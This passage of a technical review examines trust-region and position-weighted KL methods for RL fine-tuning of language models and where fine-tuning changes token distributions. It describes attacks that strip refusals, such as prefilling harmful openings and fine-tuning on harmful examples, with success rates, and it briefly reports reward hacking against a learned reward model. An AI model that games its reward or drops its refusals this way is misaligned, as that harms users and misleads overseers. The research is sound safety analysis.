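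Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often when training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Many were numbers, mathematical symbols, or words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since" that introduce a step in the reasoning. In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the clip for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1 made learning considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little, while removing only the lower one sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the model's choices became too uniform.

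### DPPO's divergence threshold

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's rule about direction but replaces its ratio test with a divergence test. DPPO drops an update if it would move the sampled token's probability further from its rollout value and the token-level divergence already exceeds a threshold δ. The threshold is the same at every position, usually 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 nats for KL.

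Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory. The simplest version therefore compares the sampled token with everything else combined, which reduces total variation to |π(yₜ | hₜ) − μ(yₜ | hₜ)|. This can underestimate the true total variation because it ignores probability that moves among the other tokens. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

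The stability test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO came close, while methods without a trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate. A DPPO run also collapsed when the only change was to measure divergence from probabilities that the training software had recomputed for the rollout weights, instead of from the probabilities that had generated the responses.

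They also looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. Blocking updates for tokens in below-average responses whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough. The blocked updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Instability in this setting thus came from a few very large drops in token probability, which PPO's ratio test can't reliably separate from harmless changes to rare tokens.

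In five larger experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. GRPO collapsed in one of them. DPPO also beat GRPO when GRPO used router replay, which makes the training software reuse the sub-networks chosen during generation.

More freedom for rare tokens can help a model find new steps in a proof, but it can also help the model find new ways to begin answering a harmful request. In case B above, the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.1% to 10%. If that happened between two copies of the rollout policy, the total variation would be 0.099, within DPPO's limit of 0.15, but the KL divergence would be 0.100 nats, twice the limit of 0.05. PPO would have begun to drop the updates when the probability reached 0.12%.

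### Smoother limits and a better test of direction

DPPO applies an update in full just inside the threshold and drops it just outside. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace this switch with a gradual weight. When an update moves a token away from its rollout probability, their method, DRPO, multiplies the gradient by

1 − |π(yₜ | hₜ) − μ(yₜ | hₜ)|/δ.

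With δ = 0.2, a token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 gets half its normal update. At 0.7 the update is zero, and at 0.8 it reverses and pushes the probability back down. For updates that already move the probability back toward its starting value, the minus sign becomes a plus, which strengthens them.

DRPO matched or exceeded the best baseline's accuracy in all six settings. A variant that applied the new weight only to tokens outside DPPO's boundary did about as well, which suggests that most of the gain comes from pulling those tokens back. It is unclear whether the paper's regularisation threshold of 12.5 is δ. If it is, every weight lies between 0.92 and 1.08 and no update ever reverses. The number may instead be a penalty coefficient, in which case δ is much smaller.

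In the same experiments, a trust region was not always necessary. Training without one gave strong results in some of the six settings, but accuracy dropped in three. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it fell from 25% to 17%.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, address the other half of DPPO's rule, the test of direction. Suppose the rollout policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.7, 0.12 and 0.18. The second token is sampled and has a positive advantage. Since its probability has already risen, DPPO treats a further rise as a move away from the rollout policy. But raising the second token's score also lowers the first token's probability, which is far above its rollout value, and the overall divergence falls. The predictive mask calculates whether the next step would increase the divergence and drops the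 update only if it would.

This correction improved accuracy over DPPO in all four settings, although it rarely changes a decision. In a separate analysis with 61 random seeds, about 1,435 tokens per seed exceeded the threshold, and the two rules disagreed on about 82 of them. Of the disputed updates that the predictive rule kept, 34.2% were followed by an increase in divergence, compared with 36.9% of those that DPPO's rule kept. This difference is so small that it is hard to attribute the whole gain in accuracy to better decisions about direction.

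### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues object to dropping individual tokens. Removing a token's gradient leaves the two policies just as far apart, and the other tokens in the response still contribute to the update as though the data were reliable. Their alternative, trust region masking, drops the whole response if the KL divergence exceeds δ at any of its tokens.

Li and colleagues also derived tighter error bounds. For a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. With additional assumptions about the divergence over the whole response, the new bound is 4.1. They call this non-vacuous, but it is still about four times the largest possible reward and can't certify a realistic improvement. The bound also holds only if every prefix the model could reach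 meets the limit, not just the sampled ones, and in that case the mask drops nothing.

In practice, masking whole responses kept mathematics training stable on Qwen3-8B-Base, while PPO clipping made the mismatch worse. Limiting the largest divergence to 0.1 nats failed on its own, and so did limiting the average to 0.002, but using both limits together worked.

Whole-response masking discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently had a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the trainer would drop 1% of 100-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length. Mao and colleagues keep token-level decisions but apply tighter limits early in the response, where their error bound gives divergence more weight.

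### Small steps from a moving anchor

None of these methods limits how far a model can move from its starting checkpoint, because they measure divergence from a new rollout policy in each cycle.

Suppose responses that begin with "Sure" earn a higher reward, and the token has a probability of 0.1% at the start. If each cycle raises the probability to its limit, PPO lets it grow by 20% per cycle, and it passes 50% after 35 cycles. With a total-variation limit of 0.15, it passes 50% after four cycles. Halving that limit delays this only to the seventh cycle.

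Qi and colleagues' results show that stable training can still end in a worse model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chat responses with those of a baseline model. After 150 steps, DPPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%, against 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the initial model. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. They attribute the lower scores to reward hacking, another name for the over-optimisation described earlier.

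Preserving refusals therefore requires something beyond a trust region, such as a KL penalty towards the starting checkpoint or safety examples in the training data. Tightening the trust region for the opening tokens would only slow the change in how responses begin, because the limit would still reset with each new rollout policy.

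## What changes in theory when the penalty varies with position

The simplest position-weighted constraint replaces the single KL coefficient β with a separate coefficient βₜ for each token. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − Σₜ βₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π₀(· | hₜ) ) ], with y sampled from π.

A large βₜ penalizes divergence heavily at position t. A developer who wants to protect the opening of a response therefore sets the first few coefficients higher than the rest, which changes the optimal policy.

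### Solving from the last token backwards

When the policy chooses the last token, everything before it is already fixed. What remains is a one-step problem with coefficient βₙ, and its solution is the familiar one: multiply each reference probability by exp(reward/βₙ) and rescale. The value of this solution, reward minus penalty, then serves as the reward for choosing the token before it, and so on back to the first token. With the actual reward as the final value Vₙ₊₁, the recursion is

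Vₜ(hₜ) = βₜ ln Σ π₀(v | hₜ) exp( Vₜ₊₁(hₜ, v)/βₜ ), summed over all tokens v,

π*(v | hₜ) = π₀(v | hₜ) exp( (Vₜ₊₁(hₜ, v) − Vₜ(hₜ))/βₜ ).

Vₜ is the highest expected reward, net of all remaining penalties, that any policy can achieve from that prefix. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a paper on web agents, proves the one-step result for a single coefficient, using the same argument as the earlier derivation for whole responses.

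The proof still holds if the coefficient varies from step to step. The coefficient can also depend on the prefix, so the recursion covers constraints that change with what the model has already written. It cannot depend on the token about to be chosen, because the penalty would then no longer be a multiple of a KL divergence and the formula above would no longer give the optimum. *MuSC* (2025), which trains models to follow complex instructions, allows this dependence.

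If all the coefficients equal β, multiplying the token probabilities adds the exponents, and every intermediate value cancels. The product is π₀(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − V₁(x))/β), the usual optimum, with exp(V₁/β) as the normaliser Z(x). If the coefficients are unequal, the intermediate values do not cancel, and the relative probability of two responses with the same reward can change depending on where in each response the reward was lost or secured.

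Mathematicians solved this problem before anyone applied it to language models. If the coefficients never rise from one token to the next, the penalty is a weighted sum of ordinary KL divergences over shorter and shorter prefixes. For two tokens, it is β₂ times the divergence of the whole response plus (β₁ − β₂) times the divergence of the first token. *Maximum Multiscale Entropy and Neural Network Regularization* (Asadi and Abbe, 2020) studies such sums for the layers of a neural network and proves that the optimum is unique. *From entropic constraints to reinforced processes* (Camilli, Contucci and Mingione, 2025) treats the same structure in statistical physics, where each level of a system has its own temperature.

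### Two tokens and one rewarded response

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each A or B, and the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each at both positions. Only AA earns a reward of 1. The penalty is stronger on the first token (β₁ = 2) than on the second (β₂ = 0.5).

After A, the second token can still earn the reward, so V₂ = 0.5 ln(0.5e² + 0.5) = 0.717. After B, the reward is out of reach, so V₂ = 0. The odds that the first token is A are therefore exp(0.717/2) = 1.43 to 1, a probability of 0.589. The table compares this policy with the optimal policy for β = 0.76 at both positions, which has the same total divergence.

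| | β₁ = 2, β₂ = 0.5 | β = 0.76 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first token is A | 0.589 | 0.703 |
| Probability of A after A | 0.881 | 0.788 |
| Probability of AA (the expected reward) | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| Probability of AB | 0.070 | 0.149 |
| Probability of BA, and of BB | 0.206 | 0.149 |
| KL divergence at the first token | 0.016 nats | 0.085 nats |
| Total KL divergence | 0.209 nats | 0.209 nats |

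The unequal penalty protects the first token, whose divergence falls by about four fifths. But the policy compensates by changing the second token more, and it earns less reward than a uniform penalty would at the same total divergence. A uniform penalty could reach the same 0.518 probability of AA with 0.165 nats. Loosening the penalty on the first token instead, with β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 2, also does worse than a uniform penalty. The policy then writes AA with probability 0.470 at a total of 0.159 nats, while a uniform penalty reaches 0.513 at the same total.

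Asadi and Abbe's procedure also produces the tight-opening policy, but in two steps. It first solves the problem with a penalty of 0.5 at both positions, which gives A a probability of 0.807 as the first token. It then moves that probability back towards the reference, to 0.589, and leaves the second token's probabilities unchanged.

For a given total divergence, equal coefficients give the highest expected reward in general, not just in this example. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also states the identity behind the uniform optimum π*, which is that a policy π's objective falls short of the best possible by β KL(π ‖ π*). If π has the same total divergence as π*, it has the same penalty, so the whole shortfall is lost reward. In the example, β is 0.76 and the unequal policy is 0.046 nats from the uniform optimum, so the shortfall is 0.76 × 0.046 = 0.035, which matches the gap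 in expected reward apart from rounding.

If a developer wants to limit total sequence-level KL, equal coefficients give the most reward for a given amount of KL, and unequal ones need some other justification. However, this result compares optimal policies. Real training runs have noisy gradients and stop early, so position weights could conceivably help during training even though they make the optimum worse.

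Camilli and colleagues also derive how strongly such a system responds to a small change in its objective. Applied to tokens, their formula divides the variance in expected reward that each choice of token creates by that position's βₜ, then adds up the results. A high coefficient on the opening therefore slows the learning of whatever the opening tokens determine, which might be whether to comply with a harmful request or which method to try on a mathematics problem.

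### Unequal coefficients in preference training

DPO's derivation survives the change. By the formula for π*, βₜ times a token's log-ratio equals Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ. Adding these up along a response gives

r(x, y) = V₁(x) + Σₜ βₜ ln( π*(yₜ | hₜ)/π₀(yₜ | hₜ) ).

V₁ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two responses. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.610 for AA and −0.390 for each of the other three responses, a difference of exactly 1.

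This cancellation does not occur in *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), which calls its loss an approximation. *Se-DPO* gives each token its own reward and solves each position separately, ignoring the value of later tokens. In the example, where the reward arrives only at the end, this method would leave the probability of the first token at 0.5 and that of AA at 0.440. Solving each position separately works only if each token's reward already includes its later consequences.

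*Se-DPO* multiplies a token's log-ratio by a factor that shrinks as βₜ grows, whereas the multiplier in the formula grows with βₜ. It describes a heavily weighted token as one that may move further from the reference. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also gives important tokens more weight, but describes them as more tightly constrained. The algebra supports the second description, since a larger βₜ means that a smaller log-ratio expresses the same reward. During training, though, a larger weight also gives the token a larger gradient, so whether heavily weighted tokens end up closer to the reference has to be measured.

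### Reasons to weight positions unequally

Unequal coefficients are justified only if total KL leaves out something relevant. For example, divergence may do more harm at some positions than at others. If each nat of divergence at position t causes harm cₜ that isn't reflected in the reward, the penalty at that position should be proportional to cₜ.

Refusals are the best candidate for a behavior that justifies a position weight. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its response was forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The opening can therefore settle much of what follows. But the harm comes from changing a refusal into compliance, and a position weight penalizes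 an equally large change to the opening of a recipe just as much. A developer who could score the harm reliably would subtract it from the reward and keep a single β. The position weight substitutes for that score, and how well it works depends on how closely position is linked to harm.

Another possible reason is that the training objective leaves out an early token's effect on later ones. Zhang and Ba showed that a GRPO-style penalty does this. The surrogate objective behind trust regions does too, and Mao and colleagues derive an error coefficient for it that grows with the number of tokens still to come. Extra weight on early tokens might make up for the omission, but position alone doesn't determine how much is needed.

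In the earlier "Sorry" and "Sure" example, where all the later divergence followed "Sure", multiplying the first coefficient by about one and a half would raise the token-level pull to the sequence-level one. If the divergence followed "Sorry" instead, the correct pull would be only about half the token-level one, and the same multiplier would make the error worse. The right correction depends on how much divergence follows each option, so a weight based on position works only if those amounts are similar across prompts. With K1 in the reward, such a weight would count later divergence twice.

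Training may also push harder at some positions than at others. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than later. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes pressure at the end of the response in reinforcement learning without answer keys, which rewards a response for agreeing with the most common answer in its group. Like *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, it argues that equal token weights restrain long reasoning more than a short span of tokens, so change concentrates in the short span, which in this paper is the final answer.

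That argument is incomplete. If an answer has a probability of 0.1% under the reference model after the reasoning, making it nearly certain adds about 6.9 nats of divergence, and changing one token earlier in the reasoning might lead to the same answer with less divergence. The argument is still a plausible account of cases where the reference model's answer is uncertain.

Uneven pressure across positions justifies an uneven penalty only if the strongest pressure is towards something unwanted, such as compliance with harmful requests or agreement on a wrong answer. Equal coefficients already let a policy change most where a nat of divergence adds the most reward, and those may be the positions where it learns the task.

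### Compounding errors

The idea that early mistakes matter more predates language models. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed programs that learn a task, such as driving a simulated car, by copying an expert. Suppose the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in situations the expert meets. A single mistake can take it into a situation the expert's demonstrations never covered, where it may keep making mistakes. Over T steps, its expected loss can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as T²ε.

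*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal derivation of an imitator's expected loss. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. An imitator that never recovers loses that step and all later ones, or T − t + 1 of the T steps. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 steps out of 100 but 368 out of 1,000. If each mistake lost only its own step, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 1. Without recovery, a mistake at the first of 1,000 steps loses 1,000 times as many steps as one at the last. A penalty with higher coefficients early in the response is meant to match this pattern.

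The pattern depends on each step adding its own loss. In RLVR, the checker usually gives one score to the whole response, so a wrong digit at the end can lower the score as much as a mistake at the beginning. If the score lies between 0 and 1, the same reasoning bounds the expected loss by the probability of at least one mistake, which is at most Tε, and early steps get no extra weight. The argument for weighting early steps more heavily is stronger when harm accumulates with each sentence, as it might in a long set of dangerous instructions.

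How fast the loss grows with length also depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a bound of uTε, where T is the length, u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

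DAgger runs the imitator, collects the actions the expert would have taken in the resulting situations, and adds them to the training data. Reinforcement learning on a model's own responses also trains the model on situations it produces itself, so the worry about unfamiliar prefixes applies more directly to SFT.

Rajaraman and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in every environment, even if it can query the expert while it acts. Their proof uses environments where the learner cannot infer the right action or its consequences in situations it has not visited. Ross and Bagnell's example is easier, since an imitator solves it perfectly after seeing one demonstration. Knowing how actions change the situation also improves the worst-case bounds, and a language model's trainer knows this because each action appends a token. But the bounds grow with the number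 of possible situations, and every prefix is a separate situation for a language model, so the bounds give no usable figure.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures error by the Hellinger distance between distributions over whole responses. A small distance limits how far the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 can fall. If some setting of the model's weights reproduces the target distribution exactly, ordinary next-token training on enough examples comes close to it, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as responses get longer.

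If no available model matches the target exactly, errors can compound again. In one construction, the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the target, but next-token prediction finds a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the sequence length, until it reaches a constant. Whether fine-tuned language models are closer to this case or to the one with an exact match is an empirical question.

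Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, this growth affects every method that minimises a sum of per-token losses. Their definition appears to include sums with different weights at different positions. If so, position weights can change which tokens a model gets right, but they can't remove compounding in the worst case.

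## Where in a response fine-tuning changes the model

The case for a tighter constraint on the opening of a response depends on how much training changes the opening and how much damage those changes do. Token-level divergences measure the change directly, but measuring the damage takes a different kind of experiment. Both results vary with the type of training.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

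Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. For each of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, they generated a harmful answer with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests. They then computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, KL(chat ‖ base), at each token of these answers. For both model families, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

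Neither of the compared models wrote the harmful answers, so these values don't add up to a sequence-level KL. They show that a chat model already several tokens into a harmful answer predicts the next token almost as the base model does. The chat model rarely produces those first tokens itself. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so making a harmful first token very unlikely makes the whole harmful response very unlikely, even if the later probabilities don't change.

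The refusal phrase that made base Llama-2-7B mostly safe also worked on Gemma-7B, and shorter phrases helped too. GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the Gemma chat model gave harmful responses to 2.1% of the requests. Starting the base model's responses with a few words of refusal therefore made it about as safe on this test as safety training did.

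The opposite experiment begins the chat model's response with the start of a harmful answer. When given five tokens of such an answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat responded harmfully to 42.1% of requests, compared with almost none normally. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five.

### How later fine-tuning removes refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The loss and gradient were largest on the opening tokens of the answers, as expected, since the model strongly favours a refusal there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

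To measure how fine-tuning had changed the model, they computed its per-token KL divergence from the original chat model on the fine-tuned model's own responses to HEx-PHI requests. The fine-tuned model came first in the KL, so these values, unlike those for safety training, are the terms of a sequence-level reverse KL. After only a few fine-tuning steps, the divergence was much larger at the first tokens than at later ones. This fits the earlier result that the chat model already continued harmful answers much as the base model did. An attacker therefore mainly had to change how responses began.

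Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same chat model on harmless data, using SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries, and Samsum, which pairs conversations with summaries. The gradient was again largest at the first few tokens. The chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples began directly with the query or summary.

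| Gradient steps | ASR, SQL Create Context | ASR, Samsum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| More than 600 | 14.9% | 25.5% |

About 90% of the increase in ASR on the SQL data, and 86% on Samsum, came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large updates needed to unlearn the cheerful opening also damaged the refusal openings, which occupy the same positions.

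Another of their experiments supports the part of this explanation about large updates. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps instead of starting at its full value, the ASR after training fell from 23.4% to 3.8% on Samsum and from 15.4% to 3.3% on the SQL data, with no change in performance on either task. With the 100 harmful examples, the ASR was about the same with the gradual start (89.4%) as without it (88.9%). The experiment shows that much of the safety loss from harmless data was avoidable without any constraint on position. But because a lower learning rate shrinks the updates from every token, it doesn't show that the opening tokens caused the damage.

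### Reinforcement learning changes few positions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves most next-token distributions almost unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a loose upper clipping limit. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO under tighter constraints. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model at every token of the trained models' answers to AIME 2024 problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

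The main measurements kept only the most likely tokens that together cover 70% of the probability, as the team's sampling settings did. A drop in a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.75 then registers as no change, because that token alone covers the 70% in both models. The team repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and still found that most positions barely changed. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning changes the ranking of the candidate tokens at only 1–4% of positions.

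Where the distributions differed substantially, the RL-trained model usually promoted a token that already ranked high in the base model's distribution. Its most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL.

Averaged over many responses, the divergence was highest near the beginning, fell through the middle and rose modestly towards the end. Meng and colleagues attribute the early peak to choices about the overall approach, and the later rise to the format of the answer and the decision to stop. But individual responses varied widely, with large divergences scattered throughout. The horizontal axis shows position as a fraction of the response's length. The first 1% of a 5,000-token response is 50 tokens, so the early peak doesn't show that the first five tokens are special.

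Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, located the peak more precisely. They compared the base and RL-trained versions of Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B at each token of the RL-trained models' solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The KL divergence between the two versions peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards, in both directions.

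A tighter trust region doesn't necessarily even out this pattern. When Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, lowering the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.28 to 1.2 reduced the number of positions that changed, but the average divergence at the start of the response was higher.

SFT changed far more of the response than DAPO did. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 reasoning examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Divergence from the base model was higher throughout the response, though it still peaked near the start. The SFT model also more often favoured tokens that had low probability under the base model. SFT trained on text from another model, while DAPO trained on the model's own responses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues showed that the source of the data can account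 for much of the difference.

### Swapping tokens between two models

A large divergence doesn't by itself show that a token matters. Meng and colleagues tested this by having one model write a response and letting a second model choose the next token whenever their Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded a threshold. Both models read the same partial response at each step, and the threshold was set between 0.03 and 0.1, depending on the test.

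The table gives the average number of swaps per response needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy, not counting swaps that didn't change the token.

| Problems and training recipe | Model writing the response | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL-trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
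| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL-trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL-trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | Over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL-trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | Under 4.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model SimpleRL's accuracy on the 2024 problems, or to make the RL-trained model lose that accuracy. DAPO improved the model more, and reproducing or removing its gains took more swaps.

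The design partly explains why the gains can be recovered. If the second model takes over wherever the two models disagree strongly, the mixture differs from the second model only where they nearly agree. For a rule based on KL with threshold ε, Meng and colleagues prove that the sequence-level KL from the mixture to the second model is at most ε times the expected number of unswapped tokens. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 unswapped tokens, the bound is 50 nats, which guarantees little, but in practice most unswapped positions have a divergence close to zero. The small number of swaps needed is therefore more informative than the recovery itself.

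To see how the effect builds up, the team also limited the number of swaps, after which the first model finished the response alone. The first few RL-chosen tokens already improved the base model's accuracy, which then rose steadily as the limit increased. Early choices can therefore redirect a whole solution. But the swaps always ran in order from the start of the response, so no run swapped only later tokens. This means the experiment doesn't show whether an early swap affects accuracy more than a late one, and Meng and colleagues say that early tokens are not necessarily dominant.

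### How much of the gain comes from the opening

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the opening of a response from what follows. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling 16 responses per problem. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the RL-trained model's token; otherwise, they sampled from the base model as usual. The first swap always produced "Alright", the word the RL-trained model usually began with.

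| Method | Average accuracy | Share of the RL gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same start, then the base model's most likely token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-trained model's choice at all disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The single word "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain, and extending it to "Alright, I" added nothing. The later swaps added 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. They involved many more tokens, since disagreements made up about 4% of the average 6,217-token response, or roughly 250 tokens. Together the later swaps mattered more than the first, though each one probably mattered less. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", but these didn't reproduce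 the benefit of the later swaps.

Other experiments suggest that the opening accounts for more of the gain. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a base model came close to full RL performance when it continued from the first 20 tokens of a solution written by a model that kept only a rank-one approximation of the RL weight change. Wang and colleagues supplied only two opening tokens. Starting Olmo-3-7B's answers with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay" raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RL-trained version.

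Reinforcement learning by itself makes these openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, the probability of Olmo's opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and that of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58.

Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain Zhang and colleagues' smaller effect, because Wang and colleagues' opening also brought Qwen3-14B to RL-level accuracy on AIME 2024. The two studies used different models and training runs, and Wang and colleagues allowed almost four times as many tokens per response. The base model's usual openings probably matter too. Olmo sometimes begins with "Answer", which leads to a short reply with little reasoning, so a better opening can help it more.

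Wang and colleagues also varied the position of the cue. Without a cue, Olmo's accuracy in that test was 38%. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised it to 69–71%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four paragraphs lowered it to 23–30%.

The early effect of opening with "Okay" comes from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the training stage, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data. The opening seems to trigger a way of answering that the model has already learned, much as "I cannot" triggers a refusal.

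### Why safety training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow safety alignment to gaps in the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer, so SFT never teaches a model to refuse after starting one. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

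They tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In half of the training draws from the harmful requests, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The training increased the KL divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with the first 40 it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Next-token training therefore doesn't have to produce shallow alignment.

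A lack of examples explains why a model doesn't learn to abandon a harmful answer, but not why training on a complete refusal should mostly change the refusal's first words. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to what it calls autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. Once a refusal has started, the base model can finish it without further training.

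The proof assumes that beyond some position, the base model gives the next token in the training data a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The loss on a token with probability p pushes up its logit, the score that the network converts into a probability, with a strength of 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, and one with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. The proof extends this from one gradient step to many, for both SFT and DPO. It requires the learning rate to be small relative to the number of steps, which also limits how far the weights can move.

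Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at roughly 0.5 rather than near 1. They call this a soft version of the assumption. But the theorem is uninformative at a probability of 0.5, because its central step bounds the squared size of the probabilities' response to a change in the logits by 2ε, which is then 1, and that bound holds for any distribution. A token with a probability of 0.5 also still gets half the maximum push.

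The argument would hold if we assumed instead that the base model already continues refusals with the same words in the same proportions as the training data. Averaged over many examples, the push at a position is the difference between the data's next-token distribution and the model's, so the average push would be zero, even when no single word is very likely. Lyu and colleagues recorded only the probability of the token that came next, so their measurements don't test this assumption.

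Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, explains the pattern by where a response becomes harmful or harmless. Let Hₜ be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then

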